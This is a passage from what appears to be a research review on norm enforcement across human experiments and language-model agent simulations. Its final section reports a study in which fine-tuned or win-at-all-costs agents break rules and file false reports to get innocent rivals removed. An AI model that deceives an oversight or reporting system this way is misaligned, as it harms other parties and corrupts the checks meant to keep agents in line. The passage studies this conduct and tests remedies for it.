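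One likely cause is that the models learn little from watching. *NormGym* used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare each newcomer's written belief with the true norm throughout the 200 steps. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps, then levelled off with incomplete beliefs and kept breaking the norm. Most people who took the test said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

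In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep a minimum distance from agents of another colour. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this imagined rule, none of which drew a penalty. The model did not abandon the rule until it received a penalty itself.

A good learner would also show some of this asymmetry. A newcomer that gets a red cross while trying to obey its current belief learns that the belief is wrong or incomplete, whereas another agent's red cross may be consistent with that belief. A single compliant move is weak evidence because most moves break no rule, but 173 of them are strong evidence against a rule that would forbid them.

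The prompts may explain some of the remaining asymmetry. The printed prompts state when the newcomer has received a penalty, and its memory keeps up to five of its own penalties from more than ten steps back. Another agent's penalty appears only as a cross in the current picture. The record of the last ten steps lists where the other agents stood but not which of them broke the norm, so the newcomer remembers their violations only if it mentioned them in its own notes. The memory limit also means that GPT-5.6 Sol never saw all 173 moves at once, although it would have seen about 30 at any one time. Recording everyone's penalties in the same way would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the models.

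Training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version practised choosing permitted actions and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It achieved joint success in 7 of 51 episodes (13.7%), compared with none for the untrained model. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4%, barely better than guessing, to 83.6%. But its beliefs still hardly changed after it saw what other agents did, because it judged moves when asked and did not use that skill to work out the norm.

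### Telling norms from habits

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defines *normative competence* as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust. Attribution is difficult because members of a community do many things that no norm requires. Claude Opus 5's beliefs in *NormGym* often contained four or more rules at once, and 43% of all the rules it stated were unsupported additions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. The Bayesian newcomer similarly accepted nine false rules along with four true ones. Extra rules do less harm than missing ones as long as obeying them takes little effort.

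*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution directly. Three language models discussed exam questions. Two of them followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and the third was a newcomer. If the newcomer's message broke the norm, the others answered only "No response." Like David's coldness in the café, this reply didn't name the offence. Newcomers given only a record of the last ten discussions largely failed to follow the norm, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet. They did much better with a separate component that studied the others' messages and edited the newcomer's reply to match.

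The same component also copied habits that nobody enforced. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks, such as using a particular symbol, and found that the models that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. *NormGym* reports a more favourable result for GPT-5.6 Sol. When all the other agents had an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move, the model still had perfect scores on six of eight norms that it had previously followed perfectly. However, joint success counts only violations and unfinished errands, so a newcomer that obeyed the norm but also copied the habit could have had a perfect score.

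Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a drawback by limiting the newcomer's answers to 200 words and giving the other members long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before each answer. Preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. The models were told about the limit, but most of them kept copying and had too few words left to follow the norm and answer the question. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they tried in the separate component, the newcomer's accuracy and its compliance with the norm both fell by more than half.

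## Do people respond to punishment, messages and disapproval in the same way?

Economists usually study how people enforce cooperation with the *public goods game*. In a common version, each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to pay into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every token in it pays 0.4 to each player. Player i, who contributes Cᵢ, earns

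20 − Cᵢ + 0.4 (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄).

If all four contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 0.4 of each token she contributes, so she earns most by keeping all 20 and sharing in what the others contribute. Like Becka's trip to the café, this benefits one person and leaves the others worse off. Contributions normally decline over repeated rounds when players cannot react to one another.

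### Punishment and messages, apart and together

*Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) used this game to compare punishment with messages. Tzeng and colleagues took the format of their simulated messages from this study. The players were 144 students in Valencia, in 36 groups that stayed together for 30 rounds. Each player kept the same ID number, so the others could follow her conduct. Everyone played without punishment or messages in rounds 1–10 and 21–30. In rounds 11–20, twelve groups could punish, twelve could send messages, and twelve could do both.

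A punishment point cost the sender 1 token and the target 3. Messages were free. Each message stated how much "one should contribute" and gave one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would otherwise be consequences. Andrighetto and colleagues use the word "sanction" only for the combination of punishment and message.

| Average per person per round | Punishment | Messages | Both |
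|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, rounds 1–10 | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| Contribution with the channels open | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| Contribution, rounds 21–30 | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |
| Punishment points sent | 1.24 | – | 0.16 |
| Earnings, rounds 1–10 | 23.75 | 25.00 | 24.94 |
| Earnings with the channels open | 21.43 | 25.94 | 28.03 |

The two earnings figures for messages follow from the contributions and the payoff formula. The 2013 paper gives the contributions in the second row as averages for rounds 16–20, but they probably cover rounds 11–20. The same team's later paper reports that range for punishment and for both, and the earnings are consistent with it. A contribution of 14.46 brings 28.68 tokens, and 0.16 punishment points at 4 tokens each reduce that to 28.03.

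Punishment alone made people contribute more but left them poorer, because the extra contributions added 2.6 tokens to average earnings while punishing destroyed 5. Groups with both punishment and messages punished far less often and earned 31% more than groups with punishment alone. Messages alone worked quickly, then lost their effect. Groups with only messages contributed about as much as groups with both in rounds 11–15 (p = 0.73), but significantly less in rounds 16–20 (p = 0.018).

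The evidence on contributions is weaker than the averages suggest. A test across all three treatments gives p = 0.07 for the second row, above the usual 5% threshold, and the difference between punishment alone and the treatment with both is only just significant (p = 0.048). The groups with punishment alone had also contributed about 2 tokens less before the rules differed, which accounts for about half of their later gap of 3.8. The evidence for differences in earnings and in the use of punishment is much stronger, with p-values of 0.0055 or lower for the same comparison. But like the simulated outbreak, the experiment lacked a control group that kept playing the plain game in rounds 11–20, so we can't tell how much either channel achieved by itself.

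### Norm salience

Andrighetto and colleagues explain these results with *norm salience*, which is how prominent a norm is within a group. People learn from messages what the norm is, and from punishment that the group takes it seriously. If they are only punished, they have to discover the expected contribution by trial and error. Messages alone are enough for them to know it, but the norm becomes less salient each time a violation goes unpunished.

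To test the explanation, the researchers built it into simulated agents. Each agent contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and its probability of contributing depends on two equally weighted drives. The individual drive favours whichever action has earned more, much as in reinforcement learning. The normative drive grows with the norm's salience, which the agent updates every round from what the others do and say. Agents also send more messages when the norm is more salient to them. The simulation reproduced the advantage of having both channels, the fading of messages, and the lower rate of punishment when messages accompanied it. Once the channels closed, the agents' cooperation fell faster than people's.

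This is only modest support, because the designers gave the agents a drive that messages strengthen and unpunished violations weaken. A simpler explanation would also account for much of the human data. If a player sends a message demanding 15 tokens, the receiver learns how much to give to avoid punishment, and players did punish others for giving less than they had requested. The message then acts as information in the sense used earlier for shaping rewards, and groups that have it need fewer punishments. But information about penalties can't explain why people who had used both channels still contributed 9 tokens when nobody could punish them. They may have kept to the norm for its own sake, or expected the others to stay generous and been willing to match them.

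### Revenge and conversation

People who punish others risk retaliation. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) summarises a 2008 experiment by Nikiforakis in which players could hit back after being punished. They retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Players became less willing to punish free-riders, and contributions fell below those in the same game where players could not retaliate.

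Andrighetto and colleagues then tested whether communication helps in that situation. They recruited 192 more students in Valencia and added a second stage of punishment to rounds 11–20. The four treatments differed in what players could write to one another.

| What players could write | Contribution | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.03 | 22.64 |
| A demand with a reason, in the first punishment stage | 15.03 | 26.55 |
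| Free text to anyone they punished in the second stage | 15.42 | 25.66 |
| Both of these | 14.05 | 25.71 |

Contributions were significantly higher in all three treatments with communication than in the one without, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. The third row is the most surprising, because those players could write only to somebody they were paying to punish. They used these messages to ask for full contributions or just to be friendly. The exact form of a message therefore seems to matter little. However, players who could communicate did not punish significantly less in the first stage than players who couldn't, whereas messages sharply reduced punishment in the 2013 experiment. If messages work mainly by making punishment unnecessary, both experiments should have shown a reduction.

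In an experiment by Janssen and colleagues (2010), groups could talk at length and decide whether to adopt a system of fines. Cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment, which conflicts with the 2013 result, as Andrighetto and colleagues acknowledge. Punishment may add less when a group can talk freely, and so make plans and promises, than when players can send only a number and a stock reason. The order in which groups got the two options also affected the results.

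Such studies are hard to reconcile because they differ in many ways at once. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) therefore varied 14 features of the game together, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 people. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' tokens. But it lowered average efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes fully. Depending on the version, punishment raised efficiency by as much as 43% or lowered it by as much as 44%.

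Alsobay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results and used it to predict how groups would do with punishment in 20 new versions of the game. The most useful predictor was whether players could chat. Scrambling that feature raised the model's error by 60%, more than three times as much as for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat. How much a punisher could take from the target per coin spent made almost no difference to the predictions.

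This supports the claim that punishment works better when people can communicate, and it is much stronger evidence than 36 groups in Valencia could provide. But it doesn't show that stating norms causes the improvement, because players can also use a chat window to coordinate punishments, make promises or calm each other down.

### Disapproval that costs nothing

The closest human equivalents of David's coldness are *disapproval points*, which take nothing from the receiver, and pictures of unhappy faces. The points come from anonymous strangers, though, while David might avoid Becka for months. Like his coldness, the points and pictures leave the rule unstated, but in these games it is easy to work out. A player who receives ten disapproval points just after contributing 2 tokens out of 20 will almost certainly know why. The experiments therefore test whether disapproval motivates people,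 but not whether they can tell what it is about.

Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) compared disapproval points with fines in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*. Their working paper reports that the points alone raised both contributions and earnings, though by less than fines did. Andrighetto and colleagues mention other experiments in which unhappy faces affected cooperation.

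Noussair and Tucker then gave players both fines and disapproval points in *Combining monetary and social sanctions to promote cooperation* (2005). Contributions and overall welfare were higher than with either option alone. Andrighetto and colleagues, however, say that the combination raised cooperation but did not prevent punishment from reducing earnings. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Groups with only disapproval points lose nothing to fines, so if groups with both options did better, adding fines must have increased earnings by more than the fines took away. Andrighetto and colleagues may have been making a different comparison, such as between earnings before and after fines became available.

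A longer experiment casts doubt on whether disapproval alone works for long. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, argue that people learn to ignore disapproval when it never has consequences. They had 56 groups of four Canadian students play 40 rounds. In some groups players could fine one another, in some they could send disapproval points, and in some they could do neither. In a fourth condition, players rated their disapproval, but nobody else saw the ratings.

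Contributions rose steadily with fines. With disapproval points they rose for about seven rounds and then declined, even as players sent more and more points. In the last seven rounds, groups with fines contributed 33 tokens more per round, out of a possible 80, than groups with disapproval points, which contributed 1.5 tokens less than groups that couldn't react at all. In the first seven rounds, groups with disapproval points contributed 8 tokens more than groups that couldn't react, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.54), even though Sparks and colleagues had chosen that period to be as favourable to disapproval as possible.

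Punishment destroyed about 22 tokens per group per round at first and still about 13 at the end, judging by the differences in contributions and earnings. Groups with fines therefore did not earn significantly more than the others in the last seven rounds, even though they contributed far more.

Groups with private ratings started with the highest contributions of any condition, 23.5 tokens above the groups without ratings (p = 0.001), even though no player could see anyone else's rating. Sparks and colleagues think this was chance, because only the first seven of the 14 groups showed it. If they are right, chance produced a bigger difference than fines did in the same early rounds, which is a reason to be cautious about every experiment with about a dozen groups per treatment, including the one in Valencia.

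People's responses to disapproval evidently change with experience, while those of the agents in the simulated outbreak are fixed. An agent gives a cold look the same weight the hundredth time as the first, whether or not quarantine ever follows. Cold looks would presumably affect people less over time if disapproval had no consequences. Hints could still work in a human version of Nest, because its agents faced real quarantine as well as hints. The closest human comparison is with Noussair and Tucker's groups that had both fines and disapproval points, which did better than groups with only one of them.

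### When the punisher is paid

A punishment can also lose its effect when people doubt the punisher's motives. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) describes a game in which one player gets $20 and either keeps it all or gives half to a second player. A third player can then take $5 or $10 from the first. Among 950 people in the first role, about 58% shared when there was no punisher and 59% when there was an unpaid one, but only 49% shared when the punisher would get a bonus for punishing.

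In a repeated version of the game, payment did make punishers more active. The last two columns below show the average amount the first player would end up with if every punishment took $10.

| | Punished for keeping | Punished for sharing | Average from keeping | Average from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid punishers | 51% | 8% | $14.90 | $9.20 |
| Paid punishers | 72% | 23% | $12.80 | $7.70 |

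Keeping the money earns $5.70 more than sharing it when punishers are unpaid and $5.10 more when they are paid. A learner that responded only to these amounts would have slightly more reason to share when punishers were paid. But people shared less, starting in their first round with a paid punisher, before they had seen one act.

Alam and Rai argue that paying punishers interferes with what punishment communicates. A person who is punished for selfishness can usually conclude that others disapprove of it. If the punisher profits, the punished person can't tell disapproval from greed, and may expect to lose money even if she shares. She may also conclude that the game is about making money. In a survey, 72% of people who imagined a paid punisher thought so, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one. Payment no longer did harm when the rules allowed punishers to act only against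 people who kept everything.

In another experiment, the program punished every selfish choice and never punished sharing, so the first player ended each round with $10 whatever she did. Sharing increased over eight rounds with both kinds of punisher, but the gap between them didn't narrow. Alam and Rai take this as evidence that experience of punishment is a poor way to repair a spoiled signal. But part of the gap may have a simpler cause. A person who keeps the money never sees how a paid punisher treats someone who shares, so those who most feared unfair punishment would have got no evidence against it, much like a reinforcement learner that has stopped exploring.

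People do not foresee this. Alam and Rai let 399 people in the second role choose what kind of punisher they wanted, and 42.5% chose a paid one, even though they could expect an average of $4.87 with a paid punisher and $5.84 with none.

Köster and colleagues also rewarded their agents for punishing, but only when they hit a marked offender, which resembles the version of the game in which payment did no harm. The agents also could not be put off by a punisher's motives, because their learning rule received only the loss.

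### Praise that leads a learner in circles

People also give feedback as if the receiver will interpret it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to train a cartoon dog on a nine-tile grid. The dog starts at the bottom left and should walk up two tiles, then right two, to reach a house at the top right without entering the garden that fills the other four tiles. After each step, the trainer responds on a scale from −1 (a shock) to 1 (a biscuit), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at 0.5.

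Suppose the trainer praises every correct step, scolds the dog for every step within the garden, praises it for leaving the garden, and gives it a biscuit for entering the house. A dog that takes each response as a comment on its last step will learn the route, but a dog that only maximises reward can walk in a loop instead. It goes up twice, right, down twice through the garden, and left to where it started. Each loop earns four praises and two scoldings, a net reward of 1, and the dog can repeat it indefinitely. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, looping forever is worth about 17, while going straight into the house is worth about 2.5 because the rewards stop there. With γ at 0.9, the dog is less patient and would go into the house, which is worth 2.08 against 2.04 for the loop.

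This mistake made the bicycle go in circles, and rewards in the form Ng and colleagues worked out would avoid it. People don't naturally give rewards in that form. In the first experiment, 36 of 39 trainers gave feedback that a reward-maximiser could exploit by going in circles. Most of them also thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, so they understood that the loop was attractive. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 24 of 37 people still rewarded the loop after training the same dog for a week of game days.

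The learner that people seem to have in mind treats feedback as evidence. It starts with a prior probability for each policy π* that the trainer might want it to learn. After steps with states sᵢ, actions aᵢ and feedback fᵢ, it computes

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*),

where Π means that it multiplies together the probabilities of all the feedback so far. It then takes the action that is most likely to be correct. Praise for going up makes policies that include that step more probable, and a second praise for the same step adds confidence but is not a prize to collect. The method is close to that of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer, except that the evidence is other people's reactions to the learner instead of their own conduct.

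Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train simulated dogs that really learned from the feedback. People taught the whole task to dogs that inferred what the trainer wanted. Dogs that maximised reward, including Q-learners, learned to stay on the path but not to finish the route, because they kept going back for more praise. The trainers did not respond by praising them less. We know these dogs could learn the whole task because a simulated trainer that rewarded only arrival at the house, and punished wrong steps, taught it to every kind of learner.

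People also expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to be as effective as a harmful one, as Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. The 40-round game suggests that this expectation is too optimistic among strangers when no consequences ever follow. It is wrong for a Q-learner, because a harmless punishment changes none of its rewards. To learn from people who teach in this way, a Q-learner would need either a model of what they mean or a designer who converts their signals into rewards that it cannot collect by repeating a cycle of actions.

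## Do sanctions and messages change how language-model agents behave?

A language model can respond to a reprimand without a designer converting it into a reward, because it learned from text in which people reprimand one another. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it continues a text, and these usually stay fixed during a task. A language-model agent reads its *context*, a text describing its situation and history, and writes what it does next. A sanction or message therefore changes the agent's later choices only if it changes the context.

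If Becka were a language-model agent, Charlie's warning would be a line in her context, and she might stay at home from then on. A Q-learner changes only slightly with each experience, but it keeps what it has learned until new experience overwrites it. Becka could forget sooner, because several of the experiments below show agents only the last five rounds. An older warning then has no effect unless somebody repeats it. A developer could give Becka a lasting memory by training the model on a record of the warning, which would change its weights.

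### A sanction as text

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, build a theory of human norms on this mechanism. They model a person as a language model that continues a text by predicting what someone like them would do in a situation like theirs. In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The model doesn't assign a numerical value to either fruit, but it will probably write that she eats the apple. If her memory also contains the sentence "It is forbidden to eat apples", the model will more likely write that she eats the banana.

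In this theory, a sanction is information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. Suppose the model gives Becka a 60% chance of going out rather than staying at home. Charlie's warning is a sanction if it lowers that chance to 35%. A warning that lowered it only to 55% would not meet this definition, but it would meet a looser one that Leibo and colleagues also give, which requires only that the sanctioned act become less likely.

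Neither definition is enough by itself. If Charlie mentions that the café has run out of coffee, Becka may stay at home because of it, but nobody has disapproved of anything. Leibo and colleagues exclude such cases by adding that a sanction conveys approval or disapproval. Convention determines which words and gestures convey approval or disapproval, and a language model has to have learned those conventions.

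Under this account, Alice's report, Charlie's warning and David's coldness all influence Becka's later choices in the same way. Quarantine still limits where she can go, but once it ends she behaves differently only if her context mentions it. Nobody has to set a certainty weight, because how seriously she takes a hint depends on how the model reads it. A bystander can learn as readily as the target. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, someone tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The friend learns something about how prime ministers should act, even though the prime minister never hears the remark.

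Incentives can still matter. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* points out that if a model's context describes a game and sets the goal of maximising some quantity, a capable enough model will write the move most likely to maximise it. An agent can therefore respond to a fine as a reward-maximiser would, if its context makes money a goal. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) illustrates how strongly a stated goal can affect behaviour. In its public goods game, four agents could punish one another over ten periods, as in the human experiments. When the instructions told them to maximise their final earnings, they contributed almost nothing.

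Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions. *NormGym* shows that language models so far do this only partly.

### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group multiplies its total contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions can then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3. Agents earn 52 tokens each if everybody contributes fully and 40 if nobody does.

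The researchers compared four conventional models with models trained to reason at length before answering. They counted an agent as a free-rider if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Contribution | Free-riders | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
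| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less than the conventional ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. But across the three versions of o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. The evidence is also limited, since most models had five runs, and o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini had only one each.

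Punishment lowered the agents' earnings. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned 37 tokens per round, less than if they had never contributed or punished. With the same contributions and no punishment, they would have earned about 47.5. GPT-4o contributed 5 tokens less than Llama 3.3 but earned more, because its agents hardly ever punished. People in the human experiment that inspired the study gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments. Enforcing a norm with rewards doesn't reduce a group's total earnings, because a reward in this game only moves a token from one agent to another.

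In every version of the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, the agents chose whether to join a group with sanctions. The models that cooperated most also tended to choose that group, but they might have contributed just as much without sanctions. To find out whether sanctions change behaviour, an experimenter has to impose them on some groups and withhold them from others.

### When punishment lowers contributions

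*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) made that comparison with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with and without a punishment stage. Punishment cost the same as in the Valencia experiments. The table gives contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens. The last column shows how much more punishment agents received for each extra token they had contributed.

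| Parameters | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 | – |

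Three of the models punished the agents that gave the most, which would teach a learner to give less. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors, and even then contributions didn't rise. Teo's agents showed almost no tendency to punish after being punished, whereas people sometimes punish generous players in revenge. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. Teo warns that the results on whom the models punished are unstable, and that the program counted unreadable punishment decisions as zero.

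Punishment may have failed for a simpler reason. None of the prompts Teo prints that ask for a contribution mentions punishment. If the printed prompts are complete, agents chose their contributions without reading that others could punish them or had just done so. At most, they would have noticed lower earnings in their history. If sanctions affect these agents only through the text they read, punishment could hardly have worked with such prompts, whichever agents it hit.

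In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with a wider range of small open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models). Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

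These agents also needed punishment less than people do. Without punishment, people's contributions usually decline, but seven of Bin Tareaf's eleven models ended the game contributing more than at the start, and only one ended up contributing less. Four were already giving at least 97% of their endowment in the last round, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions.

The results may not carry over to other models or even to other prompts. In a different game, Bin Tareaf found that listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Agents can therefore respond to irrelevant features of a text as well as to its content. Punishment does sometimes work. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a public goods game in which agents punished at first and kept contributing more than an unpunished group after the punishment stopped.

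The agent's design also matters. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tried to reproduce the finding that people who punish on others' behalf seem more trustworthy. Their agents reproduced it only when each had its own personality and an explicit step for inferring what others were thinking. The agents also needed a component for strategic planning to reproduce a second human finding, that gossip combined with the power to exclude members raised cooperation.

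Language models seem unlikely to set up costly punishment, in which one agent pays to punish another. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules their society should have. They proposed many penalties, but always ones that the simulation or an overseer would impose. No run produced a rule for costly punishment, although one did appear when the researchers let rules evolve instead.

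### Expectations and discussion

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) studies what agents do when they can talk about contributions rather than fine one another. Twelve agents play 20 rounds in groups of four, and each agent gets 10 tokens per round. In some conditions, the program privately prompts every agent after each round to state what contribution is typical and what is socially acceptable. Each agent's answers then appear in its own later prompts.

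These two questions raised contributions in all four models tested, by 0.6 tokens in GPT-4o-mini, 0.9 in Qwen 2.5, 1.0 in Llama 3.1 and 1.4 in Mistral. No other agent saw the answers. The text that changed the agents' behaviour came from the agents themselves, so it wasn't a sanction by Leibo and colleagues' definition. Asking agents about a norm may partly create the norm that researchers are trying to measure.

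Group discussion before each decision did not significantly raise contributions in any model, and in Mistral it lowered them by about a token. But it helped agents settle on a shared norm. By the last three rounds, the standard deviation of their estimates of a typical contribution was 0.10 tokens with discussion and 0.32 without it. As the rounds went on, agents made fewer counterproposals and more often recommended keeping the contribution the same.

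Muralidharan and colleagues also let agents rate one another, and the ratings affected who played with whom. Low contributors received worse ratings and had weaker ties to the other agents, but raised their next contributions only slightly. The increase was considerably larger when the group could also talk. A poor rating may resemble David's coldness in that it doesn't specify what the agent should have done.

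### Voting on a norm

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents write the norm themselves. Ten villagers fish in a shared lake, and each must eat a fixed amount every day. The prompts don't explain how fishing effort affects the lake or anyone's later catch. A round has four steps.

1. Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1 after reading its personal strategy, the community's policy and what others have done and earned.
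2. It may name one villager to punish. The program then deducts a penalty from that villager's payoff.
3. It revises its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community in a sentence or two.
4. All agents vote, and the winning sentence appears word for word in everybody's prompts for the next round.

Agents, rather than a program, judge whether anyone has broken the policy, so even a vague policy such as "fish moderately" can lead to a punishment. The first policies were not necessarily wise. In one example, GPT-4o's villagers first endorsed maximum effort, claiming that this was sustainable, then lowered the target to 0.9 by round 10, 0.8 by round 20 and 0.6 by round 30. DeepSeek-R1's villagers had reached 0.6 by round 10.

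A run ended when the lake collapsed, when the first villager starved, or after 50 rounds. To find out what helped villages survive, Gupta and colleagues removed the voted policy, the information about other villagers' results, or both, in runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

| What the villagers share | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Others' results only | 17.6 |
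| A voted policy only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23.0 |

(The last figure follows from the paper's overall average of 21.0 if every condition had the same number of runs.) A shared policy helped most, and seeing how others were doing may have reduced its benefit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitate whoever has recently caught the most. The benefit of a policy also depended on the model. With a voted policy alone, GPT-4o's villages lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' villages averaged 32.3.

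When fish were plentiful, the villages of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, outlasted those of all six other models in the main comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning in general undermines cooperation. But the two tasks differ. In the public goods game, an agent can calculate that it earns the most by contributing nothing, while a villager has to learn from experience how much fishing the lake can sustain, and overfishing soon hurts everyone.

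Gupta and colleagues also conclude that punishment can help cooperation evolve. Their evidence comes from a separate simulation of agents that follow fixed rules, in which cooperation declined quickly once the researchers switched punishment off. The language-model experiment doesn't test the effect of punishment, because villagers could punish in all four conditions. It does support the value of a message, here a rule that everyone reads before acting.

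### False reports

In all these experiments, agents might punish unwisely, but they had little to gain from accusing someone falsely. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests what happens when agents can benefit from false accusations. In one simulation, agents market products on social media and compete for users' votes. In another, chatbots compete for customers, and in a third, agents fish in a shared lake. Every agent is given the rules in its prompt and can report violators. In the simplest system, a single report permanently removes the accused agent from the competition.

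Half the agents were well behaved. The others were copies of Qwen3-Next-80B that the researchers had either fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code or prompted to win at all costs. Some of these prompts also encouraged misuse of the reporting system. The fine-tuning data had nothing to do with marketing, fishing or reports, but the agents trained on it still broke the rules more often than copies trained on good advice and secure code. Their prompts also included the rules, so in this case the fine-tuning partly overrode the prompts.

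In the two simulations with direct competitors, the fine-tuned agents also filed many false reports against innocent rivals, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misbehaving ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a model from a different developer, behaved similarly after the same kind of fine-tuning. But at the lake, the fine-tuned agents mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a marketing agent benefits from the removal of any competitor, while a fisher gains most from removing those who take too much.

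Ye and Steinhardt tried four remedies. The first is to have a small language model check each report before anybody is removed. The second also removes any reporter whose report fails the check. The other two give each agent a reliability score, starting at 2/3. An agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a score of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and the system checks the accused only when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record needs others to support its accusation. Since an agent could offset false reports with true ones, the last remedy makes every further false report more expensive:

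(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

The constant k sets how heavily false reports count. With k at 3, the scores develop as follows.

| Record | Simple score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|
| New agent | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 true reports, 1 false | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 10 true reports, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 380 true reports, 20 false | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The last row shows a weakness of the escalating score. An agent that is honest but wrong once in twenty reports eventually loses most of its influence, because the penalty grows roughly with the square of its mistakes. Simulations of 15 rounds are too short for this to matter. A system that ran for months would need to stop penalizing agents for old errors.

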